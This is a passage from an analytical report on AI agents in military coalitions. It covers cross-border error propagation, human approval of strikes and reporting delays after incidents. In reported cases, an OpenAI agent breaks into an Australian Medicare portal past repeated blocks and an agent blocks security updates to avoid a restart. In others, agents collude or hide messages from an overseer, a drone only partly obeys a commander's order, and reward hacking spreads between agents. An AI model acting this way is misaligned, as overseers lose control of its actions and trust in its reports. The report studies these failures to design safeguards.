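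D had planned for this by keeping a backup link open for fuel messages. But D had also warned C that the port might be infected, so C's cyber agent blocked everything from the port, including the backup link. D was right to isolate a suspect gateway and C to distrust a suspect port, but together they cut off a brigade that the intruder had not touched.

Better judgement by D's agent would not be enough. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the intruder controls the gateway, in which case leaving it open would do D 100 units of harm. Isolating the gateway would do D 10 units of harm. D's agent compares an expected harm of 30 with a harm of 10 and isolates it. If the late convoy does C another 40 units of harm, the coalition's total is 50, and leaving the gateway open would have been better. But if the intruder could also use the gateway to reach C's network and do 100 units of harm there,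 the expected harm from leaving it open rises to 60, and isolation is right after all. D's agent can't make this comparison because it doesn't know C's figures, and C may not want to release them.

The states could agree beforehand on a list of the gateways each one needs. C would record, without giving the reason, that it can't lose the port gateway for more than 12 hours. D's agent could then let through only fuel messages in a fixed format, or alert officers in both countries well before the 12 hours were up. C's cyber agent would need a matching exception for those messages. The list would have to be secret, since it would show an enemy which gateways matter most.

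Agents could also rehearse a response before carrying it out. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) combines language-model agents with a digital twin, an emulated copy of the network, to plan recovery from an attack. It tests this approach on a network of 33 components in three attack scenarios. A twin of D's network might show that isolating the gateway would stop D's own pumps. It would not show that this would also strand the brigade unless C supplied a description of what C's agents needed.

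### A warning that took three months

A civilian case from 2026 shows how slowly a warning can reach another country. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The government learned of the breach only in September, after others had discovered it, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported.

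Emails released to parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out in order, show where the time went.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's security team recording it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia, which runs the portal | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator | 9 days |

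OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that the inbox often received hoaxes. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

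Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they could choose whether to notify the government, and that both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. Australia plans to introduce one in 2027, with penalties for companies that don't report cyber incidents "rapidly".

Coalition members have closer ties than a company and a foreign health agency, and military networks have staff on duty at night, so the case is a poor guide to how many days a military warning would take. It is better evidence about the causes of delay, which could easily recur between allies. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second stage, because a deadline can't start until somebody knows there is something to report. The longest delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach.

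The agent also got past repeated blocks on its way to the files. Telling a coalition's cyber agent to stay on its own state's network would likewise be a weak boundary. Software outside the agent has to enforce that boundary, as in the Coalition Agents Experiment, and record every attempt to cross it.

A faster channel could create the opposite problem. If each of 32 national agents sent its partners five false alarms a day, every state would receive 155. Officers would soon neglect the channel, as Services Australia neglected its inbox. Each warning should therefore state the agent's confidence, the systems at risk and the action requested. It should also include the identifier of the original observation, to prevent double counting. A shared incident-reporting system, which later proposals take up, would need the same information.

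### Official guidance on AI agents

In May 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint advice for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Three of the five countries belong to NATO. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the dangers into five groups:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task requires.
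- **Design and configuration:** a set-up is insecure from the start, for instance because it checks permissions only once.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, such as blocking security updates to avoid a restart.
- **Structure:** connections between agents allow one failure to spread.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an error.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, listing the agent in a trusted register and refusing access to any unlisted agent. They also want strict controls on hand-offs and a person's approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until standards mature, organisations should value "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

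The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Blocking one suspicious connection might qualify, but isolating a gateway that supplies an army does not. This advice conflicts with the NATO architecture, whose agents must be able to take destructive action when they cannot reach a person. Both positions are defensible, because waiting for approval is usually safer in an office, but a vehicle under attack may be destroyed before approval arrives.

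States could reconcile them by approving certain actions in advance, for use only when the agent has lost contact with its officers. Reversibility is a helpful test for choosing those actions, but their consequences must be reversible too. D can reconnect a gateway in seconds, but the brigade will still have lost six hours.

The two documents also differ on secrecy. The NATO design calls for agents that hide from enemy malware and communicate as covertly as possible. The agencies want operators to monitor everything an agent does, including its internal reasoning, and to log all its exchanges with other agents. An agent can satisfy both if it hides from intruders but the network's owner has it on the register and receives its logs. D would find it hard to tell an ally's unlisted agent from an intruder, and would be right to remove it.

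### Cyber effects that members volunteer

Offensive operations are even more firmly under national control. In 2018, Major General Wolfgang Renner, then head of NATO's Cyber Operations Centre, said the alliance itself would not carry out offensive cyber operations but would "integrate sovereign cyberspace effects from the allies who are willing to volunteer" (Breaking Defense, 2018).

NATO calls these Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA). A NATO commander requests an effect, such as disabling the missile battery's radar for an hour. A member may agree to or decline each request. If it agrees, it plans and carries out the operation itself. *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), from the alliance's centre for command and control (NATO C2COE), defends this as a practical response to states' unwillingness to hand over their cyber forces.

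Their reluctance is understandable. *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, notes that an enemy can copy a cyber weapon after its release and will eventually repair the weakness the weapon exploited. A state that volunteers a cyber effect today may therefore lose an option it wanted to keep for its own defence. Telling allies how the weapon works adds to the risk, so the commander may have to accept the effect without being able to check its side effects or legality.

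An orchestrator can therefore help a commander write a request, but it can't assign the task to a national cyber agent. That agent shouldn't agree to requests automatically either, because doing so would turn a case-by-case decision into a standing commitment. A planning agent should treat the effect as unavailable until the state confirms it, and keep a plan that works without it. If a plan needs three separate effects and each has an 80 per cent chance of being offered, the chance of getting all three is about 51 per cent.

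Secrecy can also lead one ally's defence to disrupt another's attack. Suppose A is preparing to silence the radar, and C's cyber agent detects traces of the operation on a network that C protects. The agent can't distinguish them from enemy activity, so it blocks the traffic and warns the whole coalition. A could ask C beforehand to ignore certain traffic, but C would then leave a gap in its defences on A's word alone. Cleared officers from both states would have to settle such a request privately, because a general warning to the coalition's agents would reveal the operation.

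## How one agent's error spreads through the coalition

If a cyber agent mistakes an ally's operation for an attack, its warning spreads the error to every partner. The same can happen with any report that other agents rely on. In the northern road case, four countries have acted on A's report that a missile battery is probably in the forest. Suppose the report is wrong, and the radio call came from a forestry crew.

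### A battery that isn't there

| National agent | What it does with the error | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A, intelligence | Matches the call to old recordings and reports a probable missile crew | An officer who listens to the recording, or a satellite picture of the forest |
| B, planning | Drops the word "probably" and sends the brigade along the coast road instead | A program that compares the plan's assumptions with the confidence in A's report |
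| C, logistics | Sends the port hundreds of urgent requests to move the brigade's fuel | C's own records, which show lorries using the northern road safely that morning |
| D, network defence | Treats the burst of requests near a supposed enemy battery as an intrusion, and isolates the port's gateway | A call to C's logistics staff to ask whether the requests are genuine |

Only A can check the identification itself, because the recording never leaves A. C has good evidence that the battery doesn't exist, but its agent's task is to move fuel, and nothing in that task prompts it to check.

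The error can also return to its source. If D announces a suspected attack on the port, A's agent may take this as a sign of enemy activity and become more confident about the battery. This is double counting again, but an identifier for the original radio call won't reveal the problem unless D's warning lists the reports that influenced it.

A can withdraw its report as soon as it finds the mistake, but it can't recall C's lorries or reopen D's gateway. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem when several organisations' agents share an environment, because some failures arise between the agents, where no single organisation's controls reach. A provenance record would at least show A whom to tell.

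Telling agents that a report is false may not be enough to correct its effects. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes an invented scenario in which an enemy feeds false sensor data to eight surveillance drones, and three accept it. The commander orders all eight to ignore the false target. One drone acknowledges the order but shifts only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, because it has gathered more apparent confirmation from the same false source. The commander then resets that drone's assessments, and a provenance audit flags the source for the others. The scenario illustrates a proposed remedy and is not evidence that it works. But the difficulty is realistic, since an agent may keep conclusions it drew from a report after the report is withdrawn.

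### Four steps at 95 per cent

If each of the four agents is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all four are right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

The chain therefore goes wrong almost one time in five. Now add a check after each step that catches 60 per cent of errors, and assume that staff correct every error it catches. Each step's error rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent, and the chance that all four are right rises:

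0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.92

Longer chains do worse. With ten steps, the figures are 60 per cent without checks and 82 per cent with them.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, so that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another. This assumption can easily fail when agents run on the same model. If all four always erred on the same occasions, the whole chain would be right 95 per cent of the time, so shared faults improve the result in a chain without checks.

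Those faults do harm when the checks share them, because a checker that runs on the same model as the agent may miss the errors the agent makes. Suppose half of each agent's errors have a cause that also keeps the checker from detecting them. The checker then catches 60 per cent of the other half, or 30 per cent of the total. If the steps are otherwise independent, the chain is right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when the checker shares none of the agents' weaknesses. If it shares all of them, the chain is right 81 per cent of the time, the same as with no checker.

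### Two systems that fail together

A coalition could ask two countries' agents to identify the battery separately. If each is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases. If they always fail together, both will be wrong in 5 per cent. When the agents agree in a single case, the commander can't tell from that agreement whether their errors are independent.

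Real pairs probably fall in between. If *p* is each system's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means that the systems fail independently, and 1 means that they always fail together. At 0.2, both systems are wrong in 1.2 per cent of cases, almost five times the rate for independent systems.

Correlated failures can come from enemy deception as well as from a shared model or data source. The enemy gains most from a trick that fools every system at once. For example, an inflatable launcher might fool image models from several makers. A second kind of evidence, such as heat or radio signals, is therefore probably a better safeguard than a second model applied to the same image.

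### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

Coalition forces have suffered a failure of this kind with older automation. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. Several safeguards failed:

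| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Classification software | Its criteria covered missiles from around the world, not just Iraq's, and the descending aircraft met them |
| The Patriot crew | They had about a minute to decide, and their training stressed trust in the system over spotting false alarms |
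| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Flight routes | The procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries |

The safeguards were not independent, so multiplying six small failure rates would have wrongly suggested that such an accident was almost impossible. The board believed that the missing communications, which deprived the crew of the wider picture, might also have made it harder to obtain the unencrypted codes. The software also counted the lack of an identification signal as a sign of a hostile missile, so the missing signal could not serve as a separate check on the classification.

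The Patriot crew complied with their rules of engagement, and the Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures. The American inquiry also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had no single cause.

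The battery lacked the connection it needed to receive the coalition's flight plans, so an AI agent there would have had the same misleading evidence as the crew. Acting on it faster could even have made things worse, because the board found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. An agent with access to the flight plans might have recognised the Tornado within seconds.

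The identification equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any signal during the mission. The head of the RAF's Strike Command therefore recommended that every aircraft test its equipment with a control authority after take-off. Coalition agents need similar checks while they are operating, as well as fault-injection tests, which deliberately introduce errors to see whether the network detects them.

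### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A false report can spread even when every later agent does its job correctly. Agents can also fail because of how their goals relate to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three such failures.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. Suppose A's and B's air-defence agents are both trying to stop a drone. A's rules assign the drone to the nearest battery, which is B's, and B's rules assign it to whoever detected it first, which was A. Each agent leaves the drone to the other, and neither fires. Joint inconsistency between plans is often a failure of this kind.

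Hammond and colleagues produced a similar clash with two versions of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the national training failed in 2. Newer models might ask each other which rule to use, but there may not be time for that in air defence.

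Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. For example, A's and B's agents each aim to get their own convoy over the bridge first. Both send their lorries early, the lorries block each other, and both convoys arrive later than if they had taken turns.

Collusion is cooperation that the agents' designers don't want. Suppose A's agent drafts plans and B's agent is meant to challenge them, but their developers reward both for finishing quickly. The two might settle into B's agent approving every plan. Agents could also coordinate in secret. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time.

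A remedy for one of these failures may do little to fix another. A common rule for assigning drones would end the miscoordination, but a rule about taking turns at the bridge would fail if either state gained by breaking it. More communication generally helps agents that share a goal, but it could also make collusion easier.

### How often groups of agents fail, and why

Published failure rates mostly come from civilian benchmarks. In the recordings that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) collected, two multi-agent systems failed 176 of 296 attempts (59 per cent). That figure is a poor guide to how often agents would fail in a military headquarters, because the rate depends heavily on the tasks and the models.

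Such recordings are more useful for finding causes. Cemri and colleagues (2025) created a classification that many later studies use. It sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the proportions for a smaller set of more than 200 runs:

- 42 per cent of failures came from how people had specified the system
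- 37 per cent came from misalignment between agents
- 21 per cent came from inadequate checking of the result.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) used the larger set to estimate how often a hand-off keeps the work on target. Its estimates range from about 93 to 98 per cent. Over the three hand-offs from A to D, the work would stay on target 81 to 93 per cent of the time. This range assumes that hand-offs fail independently, and it excludes errors that the agents make on their own.

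*MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error signal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain in which later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance, much as B's agent dropped "probably". In another case, agents criticised one another's answers and suppressed a correct minority view.

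Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argued that better models alone would not remove these failures, because even an organisation of capable individuals can fail if its structure is flawed. Models have improved greatly since, but newer evidence from a setting closer to a coalition supports the argument. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had private documents and instructions, and could reach the others only through messages.

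No agent in those runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. False reports, such as one agent's claim that it had no web access, led whole groups to stop trying. Agents also left out limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements when they passed on tasks, much as C's agent did with the ban on night flights in the planning example.

Whether agents contacted each other depended mainly on whether their instructions named what the other held. C's agent would therefore be unlikely to volunteer that its lorries had used the northern road. The scenarios covered legal, commercial and technical work, and the researchers designed them to diagnose failures, not to measure how often failures occur. Even so, several recent models did no fact-checking at all, which suggests that designers can't count on agents to check one another unprompted. Designers would have to deliberately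 build into the network the checks that catch 60 per cent of errors in the arithmetic.

### Whether a central coordinator helps

The orchestrator seems the natural place for such checks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, across 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. They measured "error amplification", the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. It was 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, and 4.4 with a central coordinator. This difference does not mean that coordination cut wrong answers fourfold.

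The success rates give a more modest picture:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6 per cent |
| Separate agents, answers not compared | 37.0 per cent |
| Agents with a central coordinator | 46.3 per cent |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7 per cent |

Using a coordinator worked better than not comparing the agents' outputs, but no better than debate or a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the arrangements, error amplification by itself no longer predicted performance. The type of task mattered more. With a coordinator, performance rose by 81 per cent in financial analysis, where agents could work in parallel, and fell by 50 per cent in a planning game where each step depended on the one before. The northern road chain is closer to the planning game. The models date from 2025, so the comparison is more informative than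 the success rates.

A coordinator can also introduce errors. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) argues that the coordinator is the main weak point in such systems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that a coordinator's mistakes affect every agent below it, and those agents generally can't see the whole task. Secrecy would make this worse in a coalition, because C's agent may not know why the brigade changed roads. A coordinator that compares reports with evidence should reduce the spread of errors, but its output needs a separate check.

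### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can pass on bad habits as well as false facts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

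Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the earlier work of six neighbours and no work carried an "accepted" label. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But exposure doesn't explain every case, because some agents cheated before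 any neighbour had. It also doesn't always lead to cheating, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

A similar problem might arise in a coalition that required two independent sources before a battery could appear on the shared map. An agent with only one source could cite both A's radio report and B's rewording of it. If the software only counted citations, it would accept the entry, and every agent that read the map could copy the method.

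The mechanism could plausibly carry over to a coalition, because it needs only a weak automatic check and a shared record. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that honest agents' warnings arrive before the work is accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one marked as accepted. Reversing the acceptance after an audit reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent.

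Whether an agent copies a cheat or reports it also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But relying on one company's models isn't a reliable safeguard, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. The experiments did not cover intelligence or planning work, agents that serve different governments, or officers who review work between agents. Releasability rules would hide much of each country's work from the others. That might slow the spread of cheating, but it could also keep an honest agent's warning from reaching everyone who needs it.

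## Human approval and each country's right to refuse

An officer who listened to the radio call from the forest could have stopped the false report of a missile battery before anyone acted on it. To stop an air strike on the reported battery, the officer would need the authority to refuse, and enough evidence and time to decide whether to do so. Coalitions have long had rules about authority, but they do much less to ensure that officers have the evidence and time.

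### From a government to an agent

In the northern road case, only country A allows its aircraft to strike the battery. That permission passes through several hands.

1. **From the government to its commander.** A's government decides where its aircraft may fly, for how long and against what. Its senior officer in the coalition can tighten these limits but not loosen them.
2. **From A's commander to the coalition commander.** The coalition commander may direct the aircraft on agreed missions, an authority that NATO calls operational control. A keeps full command, which includes the power to bring the aircraft home.
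3. **From the coalition commander to subordinates.** NATO prefers central control of air operations with decentralised execution, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AJP-3.3 bite-size doctrine*. Under the Royal Canadian Air Force's *Canadian Forces Aerospace Shape Doctrine*, the delegation covers specifically assigned aircraft.
4. **From a commander to an agent.** The commander can have an agent search, compare, draft and rank. Under the American policy for Agent Network, the choice of what to strike stays with a person.

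Nobody can pass on more authority than they hold, so permissions should only narrow as they move down the chain of command, but an agent can widen them without anyone noticing. Richard and colleagues describe a system that reorders a force's priorities as the situation changes. Setting priorities is part of a commander's control, so the software acquires that power by default. An outside observer also can't tell a sensible response to new intelligence from a misreading of the commander's intent. A written delegation would help if it listed the agent's tasks, the date its permission ends and the actions that need a person's approval.

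The states would also have to agree on what terms such as "target" mean. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, counts as a target any place, object or group of people on which forces can have a physical or psychological effect. The United States, which recorded a reservation, limits the term to things that perform a function for the enemy and may follow its own doctrine in NATO operations. A village that the coalition wants to reassure by radio could therefore be on a NATO target list, and an American AI agent might take the entry to mean that the village serves the enemy.

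### What a red card holder needs to see

In US-led air campaigns, a central US headquarters assigns targets to jets from different countries. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) explains that before a jet strikes, its own country's red card team must approve. The team includes legal and intelligence experts. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research programme at Utrecht University, the team asks whether its country is allowed to strike the target, whether it wants to and whether it can with the weapons available. If the team refuses, the coalition may offer the target to another country.

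The right to refuse gave little protection in Hawija, Iraq, where a Dutch air strike killed at least 70 civilians in 2015. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) received the report of an independent investigation that the Dutch parliament had requested in 2020. The investigation found that the Dutch red card holder had no Dutch intelligence about the target, no Dutch means of checking the American information and no Dutch military lawyer to consult, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). The Dutch approved the strike after a US investigation indicated that civilian casualties were unlikely at night, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

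The Dutch forces had foreseen this problem and written doctrine for it in late 2014, but nothing changed in practice until after the strike, when they placed intelligence and legal staff in the right headquarters. The government now plans to seek letters of intent from its regular partners, covering matters such as reporting civilian casualties. Even so, the defence minister accepted that countries outside the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) will probably continue to rely on others.

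No AI agent was involved in Hawija's approval process as Just Security describes it, but an agent could easily recreate the same gap. A's red card holder can listen to A's recording of the radio call, but B's satellite picture and C's villager are out of reach. Before approving a strike on the battery, the officer should see:

- the place, the time and the weapon
- each piece of evidence, with its age, its confidence and the identifier of the original observation
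- who lives or works nearby, and how anyone checked
- whether a partner has withheld evidence that the recommendation relies on
- the last moment at which a refusal would still stop the strike.

If country B can't send its picture to country A, it could let one cleared officer from A look at it in B's headquarters. If B doesn't allow that, A's officer should be free to refuse the strike for that reason alone. The deadline for refusing matters because later safeguards may not exist. A Dutch minister had told parliament that the pilot over Hawija could have aborted the strike, but DutchNews reports that the weapons were released remotely and the pilot had no say. Silence should also count as a refusal, because otherwise an overloaded officer would approve strikes by failing to answer.

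### Thirty-six seconds each

An officer who reviews 100 recommendations an hour without breaks has 36 seconds for each. Armed forces are planning for comparable numbers. In Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026), Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, a US commander in Europe, calls that volume "beyond the human scope". If the targets were spread evenly over 24 hours, with one officer on duty at a time, the officer would have about 58 seconds for each. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, which would leave about 29 seconds for each.

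These figures overstate the load on a red card holder, who sees only the tasks for one country's forces. If a country flew a tenth of the missions against 1,500 targets in a day, its red card holder would have to approve or refuse a task about once every ten minutes. Software will also discard many targets before an officer sees them. NATO Allied Command Transformation expects its planned targeting system to reduce 10,000 potential targets to 1,000 priority ones. But recommendations tend to come in bursts, and mistakes are most likely during the busiest hour.

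If a careful check takes six minutes, checking 100 recommendations an hour requires ten officers working at once, all with access to lawyers and intelligence staff. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* proposes to raise the alliance's targeting capacity more than tenfold without adding human targeting staff. If the number of approving officers also stayed the same, they would have less than 36 seconds for each recommendation instead of six minutes.

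Sorting the recommendations gives officers more time for those that aren't routine. An officer who spends ten seconds on each of 90 routine recommendations uses 15 minutes of an hour, which leaves four and a half minutes for each of the other ten. However, if an agent does the sorting and labels the strike on the forest as routine, the officer spends only ten seconds on it. A fixed rule would be safer, such as a full check for every strike within 500 metres of a house.

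### Why a 98 per cent approval rate says little

If two of every 100 recommendations are wrong, an officer who catches both has an approval rate of 98 per cent. So does an officer who approves both and rejects two sound recommendations at random. An officer who approves everything without reading it has a rate only two points higher.

Richard and colleagues observe that, in general, approval rates rise both when a system improves and when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. They also write that software effectively takes over the decision once officers approve almost everything. A high approval rate alone doesn't show this, since officers would be right to approve nearly every recommendation from an excellent system. Exercises offer a better measure because staff can insert recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the officers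 reject.

The human-factors research that Richard and colleagues review gives reason to expect a low count. Automation usually improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but people become less aware of the situation and recover less well when the automation fails. Operators watch a system less closely when it is more reliable. People who only monitor a system also notice faults later, and then need time to work out what is happening. In studies of remote supervision, the time available was one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than experience. Explanations from the system don't reliably fix these problems, because they can make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

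Much of this research concerns people supervising vehicles and robots, so it can't show how often a red card holder would make mistakes. But it suggests that experience does little to make up for a lack of time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises the same concern about the laws of war, which call for qualitative judgments that a decision-maker may stop making when deferring to a system's statistical estimate.

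### Whether the person still decides

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The Department of War has made a similar promise for Agent Network. It is less clear how much time people will have to decide. Stanley told Congress that AI had cut targeting timelines in the Iran campaign "from days into seconds", but also said in the same statement that synchronising targeting in the region had gone from weeks to hours. A red card holder would have time to ask questions if the process took hours, but not if it took seconds.

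*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) argues from four premises that a final human decision is not enough. The claim covers only some agents built on language models, mainly those that combine battlefield data or manage a battle where people may die.

One concern is that AI agents take over choices that people or fixed rules used to make. In Davidovic's example, a commander says that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which. The agent decides which sensors to use, how much weight to give a glimpse of blue clothing and when it is sure enough to answer. It may also interpret its own rule about when to consult a person. Designers can take back some of these choices by using ordinary code outside the model to require certain sources, set a minimum confidence and stop the agent before it recommends a strike. Davidovic recommends a similar approach. This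 works for conditions that a program can check, but deciding which evidence matters is harder to reduce to a rule, and the flexibility to make that decision is the reason for using an agent.

Davidovic also holds that the selection of evidence largely explains why a force strikes one target and not another. If a police officer tells a prosecutor about a suspect's gun but leaves out a filmed alibi, the omission explains the wrongful charge better than the prosecutor's signature does. But commanders have always depended on evidence that others selected, and a prosecutor can ask for more. A red card holder who reads the original reports and rejects weak cases helps determine what the coalition hits. This objection depends on the red card holder having access to the evidence, however, and in Hawija that officer had almost no access.

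The third premise requires, at a minimum, that human judgment form a meaningful part of the explanation for an outcome. Draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but states disagree about what that requires. Many accept judgment that people exercise in advance, when they design a system, test it and set its limits. For example, if a government bans strikes within a kilometre of any hospital, that decision helps explain why the hospitals were not hit. Davidovic answers that an agent which keeps rewriting its own sub-goals can move too far from anyone's intention. This objection is more convincing for individual strikes than for the targets a force avoids altogether.

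Finally, Davidovic argues that nobody can follow such an agent in real time. A second agent would have to watch it, and the person supervising the second agent would judge whether software works, not whether a target is lawful. But a person can check the decisive evidence for each strike without following every step. At five strikes an hour, they would have 12 minutes for each.

The replies therefore hold up best when strikes are few and officers can see the evidence, so Davidovic's argument does not show that these agents are always incompatible with human judgment. The argument is strongest when agents make many recommendations and partners withhold their sources, which a coalition in a large war should expect. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and proposes better testing and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome.

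Armed forces have not settled the matter either. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, argues that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for a commander who acts on an AI recommendation. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if the operator who approves a decision cannot understand the system's reasoning.

### Approving in advance

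Time is also central to *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020), which predates today's language-model agents. Lin-Greenberg argues that AI strains alliances in two ways. First, it makes operations harder to coordinate, because only some members have the technology, governments hesitate to share the data it needs, and an enemy can corrupt the data of the least protected ally or forge a commander's orders. Second, it makes joint decisions harder, because events move faster, allies trust AI to different degrees, and false videos of leaders can make governments doubt one another.

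The evidence on trust is limited. In the 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 13 per cent of respondents in Japan trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey. The survey measured public attitudes, and officers who use a system every day may think differently.

The argument that AI leaves less time for debate is stronger, but AI can also leave more. If an enemy battery will move in 30 minutes and analysis takes 25, five minutes remain for consultation. Software that does the analysis in one minute leaves 29. AI therefore shortens the debate only if the enemy also speeds up or commanders use the time saved to strike sooner.

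Consensus can still be too slow. If five governments must agree and each has a 90 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance that all five answer in time is only 59 per cent, even if none objects. Lin-Greenberg's remedy is to authorise commanders in advance, and NATO has done this before. In the 1970s, the alliance cut its estimate of how long the Warsaw Pact needed to prepare an attack from 30 days to 14. That left four days for deliberation instead of a week, so NATO gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures. It later considered letting lower-level commanders fire at incoming missiles without asking first.

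Both precedents are defensive. There is little doubt that a government would want an incoming missile stopped, but whether it would want to strike a forest depends on who is in it. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that junior commanders may use force in ways their governments would not want, and that an enemy gains more chances to deceive those commanders. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 also acted within rules its superiors had set beforehand.

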